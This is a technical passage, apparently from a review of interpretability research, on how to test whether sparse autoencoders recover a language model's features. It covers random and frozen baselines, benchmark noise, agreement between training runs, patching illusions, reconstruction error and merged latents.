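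Karvonen and colleagues also found a latent that detects a knight on e2 or e7. It may detect an opponent's knight one square from the opponent's back rank, which would be e2 if the opponent plays White and e7 if the opponent plays Black. The latent would not perfectly match either entry on a list that has separate entries for e2 and e7.

Linear probes help to interpret a low score. For forks, in which one piece attacks two others, the best latent had an F1 of only 0.38, but a linear probe reached only 0.68. The network may represent forks poorly or nonlinearly, so the low score does not clearly show that the autoencoder failed. A high probe score, however, does not prove that the network has a separate feature for a concept. If a network stored only combinations of pieces, a linear probe could still detect a knight on f3 by adding up all the combinations that include it.

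Makelov and colleagues reduce this problem by checking that their attributes can reconstruct the activations and control the model's answers. They acknowledge that other, fundamentally different sets of attributes might pass the same checks. Researchers could test the chess combinations further by keeping the network fixed and training new autoencoders on positions where particular pieces occur together less often. If the latents for those combinations disappeared, they would depend on the autoencoder's training data and would be weak evidence that the network uses the combinations as units.

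## Random baselines and repeated runs

Researchers have no complete list of a language model's features, so they judge dictionaries by indirect scores, such as how well a short description predicts when a latent is active. They can check what a score measures by removing the thing it is supposed to measure and recalculating the score. The chess network with random weights was such a control, and the scores there were far lower.

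A score that stays high in such a control is weak evidence of recovery. Suppose 95% of dictionaries that recover the features pass a test, and so do 90% of those that don't. Passing then multiplies the odds of recovery by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If only 5% of the dictionaries that don't recover the features passed, passing would multiply the odds by 19.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

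Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first had Pythia's weights from before training. For the second, they redrew all the weights at random with the same mean and variance as in the trained model. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. They also ran the trained model on meaningless input, giving every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

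To score a latent's interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe the latent from examples of text that activated it. They then marked tokens in new examples and had a language model use the description to judge whether those tokens activated the latent. The score was the accuracy of these judgments, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for getting every one right.

In the largest model, interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the meaningless input were close to chance. The trained version's explained variance was also closer to the random version's than to the meaningless input's. The interpretability gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models. This fits an earlier result, cited by Heap and colleagues, in which such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. The scores were also insensitive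 to the quality of the autoencoder. In Pythia-1B, very small dictionaries with only four active latents reconstructed the activations much worse but had similar scores.

Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained from random models, the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens. The entropy is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and ln 10, or about 2.3, if it responds equally to ten. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers. In random models, it stayed low, so most latents responded to one or a few tokens. For example, one latent in an untrained model responded to "trainers", whether the word meant people who train others or running shoes. Some latents in the trained model responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, a combination missing from the random models.

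Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, text may already have a sparse structure that random weights preserve. If an input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a list of mostly zero values, multiplying it by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions are new, but the values are unchanged. Second, random networks may add sparse structure. After passing through a small random network, normally distributed noise was almost as easy to reconstruct with sparse latents as data the researchers had built from sparse features. They do not determine which explanation matters more in transformers.

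Under the first explanation, an untrained embedding layer can satisfy the definition of superposition. Pythia has far more tokens than dimensions, so even random token vectors must overlap, but a decoder can still identify each token because only one occupies each position. Finding a sparse dictionary in a trained model therefore doesn't show that training produced the arrangements of directions that toy models predict.

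But a latent found in a random transformer, such as one for "trainers", may still accurately describe what the activations contain. The control mainly shows that interpretability scores cannot establish that a latent reflects something the network learned. It is weaker evidence about whether the autoencoder found the right directions.

### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a control that addresses the directions more directly. They kept the trained language model and stopped parts of the autoencoder from learning:

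- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns when to activate them.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that read the activation vector stay random, while the activation thresholds and the directions learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at or above 0.8.

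They compared these versions with fully trained autoencoders on reconstruction, interpretability, probing and causal editing. The probing test predicts labelled properties of text, such as its language, from the one or five most informative latents. The editing test replaces some latent values for one entity with those for another. For example, the goal might be to change the country a model associates with Paris to Japan without changing the associated language. The editing score is the average of how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same.

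The best baseline reached an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. The table gives the other scores for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In the table, the frozen decoder's starting directions were drawn to match the spread of real activations.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
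|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. However, no single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every test, and the headline figures of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing come from different baselines. Over three seeds (the numbers that set a run's random choices), the trained autoencoders were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on one-latent probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30.

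An edit with no effect would have an average editing score of 0.5, because it would never change the intended attribute and would always preserve the others. Relative to that baseline, the frozen decoder gains only 0.05, compared with 0.22 for the trained autoencoder. In layer 19 of Gemma and in the layer tested in Llama-3-8B, both trained and frozen autoencoders scored close to 0.5, so Shi and colleagues consider layer 12 of Gemma the informative case. In that layer, only the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained autoencoder at editing.

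A soft-frozen decoder can still learn a lot. Suppose a latent starts in direction d₀, and a feature has a perpendicular direction w. Training can move the latent to

0.8d₀ + 0.6w,

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature and satisfies the limit. The encoder has no such limit, so it can learn to read the feature accurately. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents are active, so a soft-frozen autoencoder could do well on them because it has learned real features.

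Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with any given feature. The calculation is correct but doesn't rule out weaker alignment. Their results with a stricter limit support their view better. When they required a similarity of at least 0.95 with the starting direction, a latent's similarity to a feature perpendicular to that direction could be at most 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the editing score was still 0.68. In this test, many partly aligned latents may be able to produce an edit together, even if none of them matches a feature well.

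For scores that depend on when latents are active, the frozen encoder is the more demanding control. Only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. Probing with a single latent gave an accuracy of 0.64, which is still above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of random latents, some will match a labelled property by chance. Such matches raise the score on a probing test that picks the best latent for each property.

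Limiting an edit to a few latents also makes random directions less useful, because it usually takes many of them to add up to a particular change. Shi and colleagues report that on the name-prediction task in GPT-2 small, frozen decoders did much worse than trained ones when only a few latents could change.

### The SAEBench audit

SAEBench is a widely used collection of evaluations for sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of them. He first scored the same dictionary five times with different evaluation seeds. Because the dictionary did not change, any variation in the scores came from the evaluation.

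If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the scores of two dictionaries, each scored once, must differ by about 3.93s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The table gives this minimum difference for a dictionary with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The last two tests remove latents and measure the effect on linear probes.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
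|---|---|---|
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing with five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. If one-latent probing was similarly noisy, the gap of 0.03 between trained and frozen autoencoders would also be too small to rely on in a single comparison.

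Autoencoder rankings can change with retraining even when repeated evaluations of the same autoencoders give similar scores. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each. The differences between variants were clearly larger than the training noise on only seven of 34 metrics, four of which measured reconstruction. On several others, including one-latent probing and spurious correlation removal, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who trained each variant once could easily mistake a difference caused by the seed for a better design.

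Chanin also used a positive control, a dictionary that should get a top score because it contains the correct answers. He built it for SynthSAEBench, the artificial benchmark with 16,384 known features, by giving it the exact directions and values of the first 4,096. He then compared it with 35 trained dictionaries of the same size.

The exact dictionary ranked below 11 of the trained ones on spurious correlation removal. In this test, researchers train a probe on data in which two properties always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. They then remove the latents most linked to the unwanted property and measure how much of the probe's bias disappears. In the exact dictionary, the unwanted feature has one latent, so removing ten also removes nine that don't represent it. The test may favour dictionaries that spread a feature over several latents, though Chanin did not establish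 that this caused the low ranking.

The test became more misleading when it removed more latents. With ten removed, its ranking of the dictionaries correlated at 0.65 with how well their directions matched the true ones. With 500 removed, the correlation was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score lower. On Gemma, with 500 latents removed, scores on both latent-removal tests fell as training progressed. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

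Probing tracked the true directions much better, but its scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish good dictionaries. With 16 latents, almost every trained dictionary detected individual features with over 99% accuracy, although how well their directions matched the true ones varied widely. Chanin could not compare the interpretability and causal editing scores with known features, because those tests need real text or a real language model. Those scores are also among the ones on which the frozen baselines came closest to trained autoencoders, so their low noise is little evidence that they measure recovery.

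### How many latents recur in a second run

If an autoencoder finds the network's own features, a second run with different random starting weights should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on a layer of Pythia-160M. They trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on eight billion tokens. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

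Researchers matched latents one-to-one between two runs, once by their decoder directions and once by their encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% in Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 latents.

These figures are far above what random directions would give. The latents that don't recur might still represent real features. If the network has more features than the dictionary can hold, each run could learn a different selection. But if every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, only about 1.3% (0.58⁸) of one run's latents would fail to appear in any of eight others. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Some latents recur reliably and many seldom do, so random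 selection from a single pool of equally likely features can't explain the result.

Latents without a match were often interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in another run responded to fragments of longer words, and the average similarity between the two was only 0.10. Latents found in more runs had higher interpretability scores on average, but a clear description does not guarantee that a latent will recur. The most frequently active latents recurred in every run and the rarest in none, but many unmatched latents were active more often than typical shared ones, so frequency did not reliably predict recurrence either.

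### Why agreement figures differ

Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents recurred. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference mainly to smaller dictionaries and the use of a ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK. Their own experiments support both explanations, since agreement fell as they added latents and was higher for designs trained with an L1 penalty. Agreement also fell when they allowed more latents to be active, and rose with longer training.

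The choice of summary can also change the reported figure. Suppose 42% of latents have a match with a cosine similarity of 0.95 and the rest have one of 0.3. Researchers could report either that 42% of latents recur or that the average similarity is 0.57. Requiring one-to-one matches can also change the figure, but Paulo and Belrose found that it made little difference in their data.

Studies also differ in what they vary between runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust across two seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the sample of training data. Changing the data as well is a more demanding test than changing the starting weights alone, but two runs can have similar losses with different latents.

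Incomplete training could lower agreement even when two runs detect the same feature. Korznikov and colleagues found that many directions in one autoencoder were still close to their random starting values after 10% of training, although explained variance had already reached 0.82, close to its final value of 0.86. If two latents start in unrelated directions d₀ and e₀ and both learn the same feature w, they might end at 0.8d₀ + 0.6w and 0.8e₀ + 0.6w. Their cosine similarity would then be about 0.6² = 0.36, too low to count as shared. This may partly explain why longer training increased agreement. Comparing when the latents are active would help identify such cases.

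### Canonical units, stitching and meta-SAEs

Low agreement between runs raises the question of whether a network has a single correct list of features. Researchers call the units on such a list canonical. A dictionary of canonical units would have to be complete and have no latents that split into simpler ones.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) addressed these requirements in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. One of their methods, stitching, moves latents between dictionaries of different sizes. Suppose a small dictionary has a latent for dogs with direction w, and a larger one has a latent for poodles with direction w + u, where u is perpendicular to w. The activation for a poodle is w + u, so the small dictionary misses u. Adding the poodle latent while keeping the dog latent gives 2w + u, which counts the dog part twice. Replacing the dog latent with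 the poodle latent reconstructs this activation exactly. In contrast, adding a latent for something entirely missing from the small dictionary would reduce the error without replacing anything. Stitching can therefore distinguish latents that add new information from latents that more finely divide information the small dictionary already had.

Researchers use a meta-SAE to test whether a sparse autoencoder's latents are atomic. A meta-SAE is a second sparse autoencoder that tries to rebuild each direction in the first one's dictionary as a sum of a few simpler directions. Paulo and Belrose cite research on meta-SAEs as evidence that latents are not atomic, because a meta-SAE can break them down into more specific features. They suggest viewing feature discovery as a search for useful categories that researchers can keep dividing.

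The parts found by a meta-SAE may not be the network's true units. A meta-SAE favors sparse descriptions, as the original autoencoder does, and it can also rebuild part of a random vector from a few directions. The decomposition would be more convincing if the meta-SAE did much worse on random directions with the same overall spread.

### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

Dictionaries can also differ in their individual directions but span the same space, as the title of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests. Suppose a network represents a quantity as a circle. One run learns three latents in the circle's plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each latent's best match in the other run has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared, but both sets can reconstruct every point in the plane. Bhalla and colleagues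 found a similar pattern for curved features.

To compare two subspaces, researchers can calculate what share of the squared length of directions in one lies in the other, on average. In the example, the share is 1. For two random k-dimensional subspaces in a layer of width m, it averages k/m. In 768 dimensions, that is about 0.3% for two planes but half for two 384-dimensional subspaces. A claim that subspaces are stable therefore needs a random baseline with the same number of dimensions.

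Even if a plane is stable across repeated runs, the network may use it for one circular feature or for several separate ones, as with the circle of months.

Researchers can also compare features matched across training runs by their effects on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes reporting how many matched pairs pass an output test, alongside how many have similar directions. Such a test could reveal pairs whose directions are similar but whose removal affects the model differently. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

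### What agreement between runs can prove

Two runs can learn perfectly matching latents without separating the features, because absorption or an overly strict limit on active latents can make the wrong directions the best solution to the training objective. Agreement across seeds shows that the data and the training method largely determine a latent, but not that the latent corresponds to a feature in the network.

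Autoencoders can also have similar latents because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, shared a seed. They suspect that this helped another study match latents between neighbouring layers. If two latents each keep a similarity of 0.8 with the same starting direction, their similarity to each other is 0.64 even if what they learned is unrelated.

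Agreement between runs is stronger evidence when the runs share fewer biases. Researchers could vary the training data, sparsity rule and dictionary size as well as the seed. They could also measure agreement on a transformer with random weights. If autoencoders repeatedly find the same single-token latents there, similar agreement on a trained model would not show that training created those features.

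## Testing whether the network uses a recovered feature

A latent can match a direction in the activations and recur in every training run even if no later layer reads it. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to intervene on the activations, usually by ablation, patching or steering.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that is useful for comparing these interventions. It takes a number x, computes three hidden activations h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

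y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output always equals the input, x. The third neuron carries x to the output. The first neuron also varies with x, but it doesn't affect the output. The second neuron is always 0, although it could affect the output if it were not.

Ablation removes a component of the activation, patching replaces it with its value on another input, and steering adds a chosen amount to it. The table gives the output for x = 1. Without intervention, this output is 1.

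| Component changed | Ablation | Patching from x = 5 | Steering by adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second neuron | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Third neuron | 0 | 5 | 2 |

If ablation changes the output, the network depended on the component for that input, at least compared with the value that replaced it. If the component is never normally zero, setting it to zero could do damage because the activation is unusual rather than because information is missing. Researchers therefore often substitute the component's average value or its value on a randomly chosen input (resample ablation). An ablation with no effect is also ambiguous, because the component may already have been zero, like the second neuron, or other parts of the network may have taken over. Makelov and colleagues cite a study of language models by McGrath and colleagues in which removing one component caused later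 ones that normally do little to become active.

Patching tests whether an activation carries specific information. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save a component's activation from this prompt and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the inserted activation was enough to switch the answer in that context. Other components might do the same, so patching the circle of days did not show that language models depend on the circle alone.

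Steering is the weakest evidence about what a network normally does. In the tiny network, it has its largest effect on the second neuron, which carries no information. Successful steering shows only that later steps respond to the direction. That may be enough to control a model, but explaining it also requires evidence that the direction varies in normal use and that the variation matters. Editing many latents at once provides even less evidence about any single one, as the editing scores of dictionaries with nearly frozen directions showed.

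### A patch that creates its own route

Patching along a direction v of length 1 changes only the activation's component in that direction. If h_A is the activation from the source prompt and h_B is the one to be changed, the result is

h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v.

The direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) lies halfway between the first and second neurons of the tiny network. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) for x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) for x = 5. Their components along v are 0.71 and 3.54, so patching the component for x = 5 into the activations for x = 1 adds 2.83v = (2, 2, 0). The patched activations are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. However, the third neuron, which normally carries the input, still has the value 1.

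Ablation and steering are just as misleading. Ablating this direction changes the output from 1 to 0, as ablating the third neuron does. Steering along it by 1 raises the output to 2.4.

Let r = (1, 0, 1) be the weights that produce the hidden activations and s = (0, 2, 1) the weights that read them. Patching from input x′ into input x along v then changes the output by

(x′ − x)(v · r)(v · s).

The factor v · r measures how much the activity along v varies with the input, and v · s measures how strongly that activity affects the output. A successful patch needs both, but they can come from different parts of v. Here, the first neuron's activity varies with the input, and the second neuron's activity affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch changes the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

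They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the name-prediction task. Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the repeated name's position, and that heads in later layers copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and contributes little.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching switches the model's answer. They searched the MLP's neurons and the residual stream after layer 8, and tested the directions on new names and sentence templates. They then split each direction into a part that affects the next step and a part that doesn't. The MLP has 3,072 neurons and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on its output. For the residual stream, they defined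 the first part using the 192 dimensions from which three of the copying heads compute where to attend.

The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the correct name. A fall of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average, which was the aim of the patch.

| What the researchers patched | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
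| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the part that the output weights ignore, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the copying heads were most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they could still find a direction in it with a stronger effect than the original.

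The same reasoning applies to editing facts. In GPT2-XL, the researchers found patches that changed which city the model named for a landmark, and these patches also failed when the ignored part was removed. They showed that a well-known method for rewriting a fact in an MLP's weights closely resembles such a patch in layers 20 to 35. This may explain why Hase and colleagues earlier found that these edits work whether or not the fact is stored in the edited layer. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

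### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions are common but regard them as a normal consequence of distributed representations. Activations naturally vary in dimensions that don't affect the next step, so a direction fitted to real activations will usually lie partly in those dimensions. A direction isn't spurious just because it loses some of its effect when those dimensions are removed.

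To show this, Wu and colleagues apply the test to the third neuron of the tiny network, which does carry the signal. The neuron's direction is (0, 0, 1), and the readable part of that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this readable part from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8, a fifth of the intended change, so by this standard the third neuron would be an illusion too.

The calculation leaves the readable part at a length of 0.45, but patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. In this example, rescaling the vector returns the output to 5 and removes the loss of effect entirely, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger. Their conclusion about the tiny network still holds, but for a different reason. The network's output weights form a single direction, so the misleading direction and the third neuron have the same readable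 part after rescaling. Both therefore pass, and the test can't distinguish between them.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The model answers about 92% of the prompts correctly, and the MLP patch switched only 4.2% of answers. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They object to measuring the fall in preference because it can be large without affecting behaviour. If a model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half but the answer stays the same.

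That objection is right about the measure but doesn't describe this experiment well. GPT-2 small typically favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference would reduce this to roughly 6.5 to 1. That is a substantial effect for one direction in one component, even if it rarely changes the answer. The criticism of the landmark experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each of those directions to a single pair of facts, so a direction might only produce the answer it was trained to produce.

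Neither side disputes the mathematical result that a patch can change the answer as intended even when the patched component has no such effect in normal operation. The case against the MLP direction in GPT-2 is fairly good, though it depends on several tests together. Patching the whole MLP had almost no effect, and random weights worked as well as trained ones, so the direction's success is little evidence of anything the MLP learned. Removing the ignored part of the direction can give a useful warning but cannot settle the question alone.

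Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two real position signals that normally cancel. They think this unlikely because, by their argument, every MLP between the two groups of heads should have a similar direction, and it would be surprising if all of them contained cancelling signals. Their view also depends on treating an MLP and the residual stream as separate parts. Rotating the hidden layer of the tiny network makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal, so calling it misleading is partly a choice of description. In a transformer, the same rotation would mix activations from different components.

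Researchers can reduce the risk by patching the residual stream, because everything a layer computes for a token must pass through it. They can also trace which components write the signal and which read it. Wu and colleagues did part of this for the position signal. They fitted directions at successive points in layer 8 and used them for patching. The patches produced the intended answer 11% of the time at the layer's input, 48% at the output of its attention heads and 69% at the layer's output. The signal therefore appears mainly where the attention heads write to the stream, which agrees with the original analysis.

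### Variance and effect

Sparse autoencoders have a related problem, because they are trained to reproduce variation whether or not later layers use it. Suppose a component of the activation has variance σ², and changing the component by 1 changes the output by g. If its value is replaced with one from a random input, the average squared change in the output is 2σ²g². Leaving the component out of a reconstruction adds σ² to the average squared error, regardless of g. A component with a variance of 100 and g = 0.01 has an average squared effect of 0.02, while one with a variance of 1 and g = 1 has an effect of 2. Training an autoencoder on squared error would nevertheless strongly favor reconstructing the first component over the second.

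*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes a real example, the direction in GPT-2 small for which an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents. The activations before layer 10 vary most along this direction. When the researchers resampled the component along it at every token except the first, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions (0 if they are identical) was only 0.01, the smallest value among the 30 directions with the most variance.

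The evidence shows that ordinary variation along this direction at later tokens hardly matters, but the network may still use the direction in other ways. Much of the direction's variance comes from extreme values at the first token, which the experiment did not change. The second autoencoder, which used two latents for the same region, reproduced the component almost perfectly at the first token (correlation 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.262). Resampling also keeps the component close to its usual average, and later layers may rely on that average as they would on a bias.

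In layer 6, an autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output and later activations needed about 37 active latents per token to keep the increase in the model's loss to 0.125. An ordinary autoencoder needed about 69 to keep the increase to 0.145.

The researchers also trained a version on the final predictions alone. It needed even fewer active latents, about 28, for a loss increase of 0.144, but activations in later layers differed much more from the originals. The model may have reached similar predictions through a different computation. Comparing later activations is one way to detect reconstructions that preserve a model's behaviour but not its computation.

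### Matched latents that stay silent

Interventions can also show that a latent is wrong when its direction alone makes it seem correct. Bal tested this on a ReLU toy model with 32 features and eight dimensions, which stored only 22 of the features. He trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on the model's activations. For each stored feature, he found the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity, then presented the feature by itself and ablated the latent.

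In an autoencoder that allowed four active latents, two of the 22 matched latents were silent, meaning they were never active when their feature was present. A worse autoencoder, which allowed 13 active latents, had 17 silent matches out of 22. Ablating the silent latents had no effect because they were already zero. The abstract describes the 17, or 77%, as matches above a cosine similarity of 0.90, but the detailed results count all 22 matches and name only one silent latent above that threshold. When Bal retrained both autoencoders with a stricter procedure for reproducing results, the better one again had two silent latents among 22 matches above the threshold, and the worse one had three among 18.

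Most of these cases occur because the toy model stored two features in opposite directions, as it did with features 1 and 8. One latent had a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1 with feature 1 and almost exactly −1 with feature 8, so matching by absolute cosine similarity paired it with both. Latents can't be negative, so it was always active for feature 1 and never for feature 8. Opposite pairs accounted for every silent match in the main rerun.

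Much of the effect therefore comes from ignoring the sign. In the additive model with non-negative values, a latent that points away from a feature has not recovered it. With 128 latents in eight dimensions, another latent may well point toward feature 8 and respond to it, but a search for the highest absolute similarity can miss it.

One silent match in a run on a different computer platform had another cause. The latent pointed in roughly the right direction, with a similarity of about 0.92, but TopK selected other latents instead. Correcting the sign would not fix this failure.

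The silent latents also show that steering and ablation can give conflicting results. When Bal forced the shared latent to a negative value, the toy model's output for feature 8 rose by 310 times the average change in its other outputs. Ablating the same latent while feature 8 was present had no effect. Steering worked because the latent's direction is opposite to feature 8's, but the latent would still be useless for detecting that feature.

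This study is small, with two autoencoders and 22 stored features. A further check on GPT-2 small used 83 concepts, each defined by eight prompts that contained it and eight that did not. Only seven concepts had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those latents was silent, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to almost 60%. Checking whether a latent is active when its feature is present takes little effort, and without that check an ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret.

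### What the dictionary leaves out

Intervening on latents changes only the part of the activation that the dictionary reconstructs. The rest is the error, e = h − ĥ, which may contain information that later layers use. To avoid disturbing the network, researchers can edit a latent and add e back unchanged. But part of the same feature may remain in e. In the earlier calculation for an L1 penalty, a latent for a feature of value f settles at f − λ/2. Ablating the latent removes that amount and leaves λ/2 of the feature in the activation, so the measured effect is too small.

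In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted linear maps from the original activation to the error on 150,000 tokens and tested them on another 97,000. Depending on the autoencoder, the maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. A linear probe predicted the error's squared length better, usually explaining 70% to 95% of its variance.

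Missing features could make the error predictable in this way, whereas random noise would not. Suppose a dictionary has no latent for a feature with direction u, and u is perpendicular to everything the dictionary represents. The error is then (u · h)u, a linear function of the activation h. Engels and colleagues interpret the predictable part of the error as containing features the dictionary has not learned yet. In the middle layers, this part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant for a given number of active latents. If that trend continued, larger dictionaries alone would never remove all of the error.

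Autoencoders trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well than those trained on the predictable part, and their latents were less interpretable. This suggests that the unpredictable part contains fewer simple features. A slower search for the best latents on each input hardly reduced the unpredictable part, so a weak encoder is probably not its main cause. Some missing features in superposition could still end up there, because a linear map recovers features poorly when they overlap strongly.

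Engels and colleagues inserted the two parts separately, and each raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size. They also cite Gurnee's finding that replacing activations with reconstructions does more damage than random changes of the same size. Later studies found that this gap disappears when the random change points along the difference between two real activations. The reconstruction errors may therefore be harmful simply because they lie in directions the network uses.

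This limits explanations that trace a computation from latent to latent. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* cites work by Marks and colleagues in which a significant share of some features' effects on the model passed through the reconstruction errors. An explanation of such a computation has to include the errors as a separate component, and nobody has described what that component represents. The latents can still be correct, but a diagram of them alone would leave out part of the cause.

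### When a dictionary merges two features

A dictionary with one latent for two properties of the data may look wrong even if the network itself has merged them. For example, training the two-feature toy model without a bias can reach a solution that stores only the sum of two independent features. A dictionary with a single latent for that sum would describe the network correctly, but comparing it with a list of the data's features would count it as an error.

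The argument fails in other cases. The toy model keeps features 1 and 8 separate, although Bal's shared latent matches both. The model has a separate output for each feature, and its ReLU sends positive activity along the shared axis to one output and negative activity to the other. Hedging also produces mixed latents when the network stores the features in perpendicular directions. Because a merged latent can appear whether or not the network merges the features, deciding which it does requires evidence from the network.

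Researchers can start with inputs that each contain only one of the two features. If no decoder can use the layer's activations to tell which feature an input contains, the layer does not encode the distinction, and no dictionary for that layer could recover it. The decoders should include nonlinear ones, since a linear probe can miss features that share a dimension. If a decoder succeeds, the layer still encodes the distinction, but later layers may not use it.

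To test whether they do, it helps to write the contribution of the two features as

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ = ½(f₁ + f₂)(w₁ + w₂) + ½(f₁ − f₂)(w₁ − w₂).

A latent along w₁ + w₂ can represent the first term but not the second. Researchers could keep the first term fixed and replace the second with its value from other inputs. If the output and later activations stay the same, even on inputs where the two features have different values, the network uses them as one feature and the merged latent better describes its computation. If the output changes as it would after swapping one feature for the other, the dictionary has lost a distinction that affects the output.

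This test needs good estimates of w₁ and w₂ from labelled inputs. It can also produce the patching problem described above, because the direction w₁ − w₂ may combine variation that doesn't affect later layers with a dormant route to the output. Researchers should take the replacement values from real inputs and check which later components respond. A null result applies only to the behaviour they measured, since a distinction that doesn't affect the next word may affect the text several sentences later.

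The retraining test proposed for the chess combinations also applies here. Researchers can retrain the autoencoder on text in which the two features appear separately more often. If the merged latent then splits, the merger depended on the training data. If it does not split, the network becomes a more likely cause of the merger.

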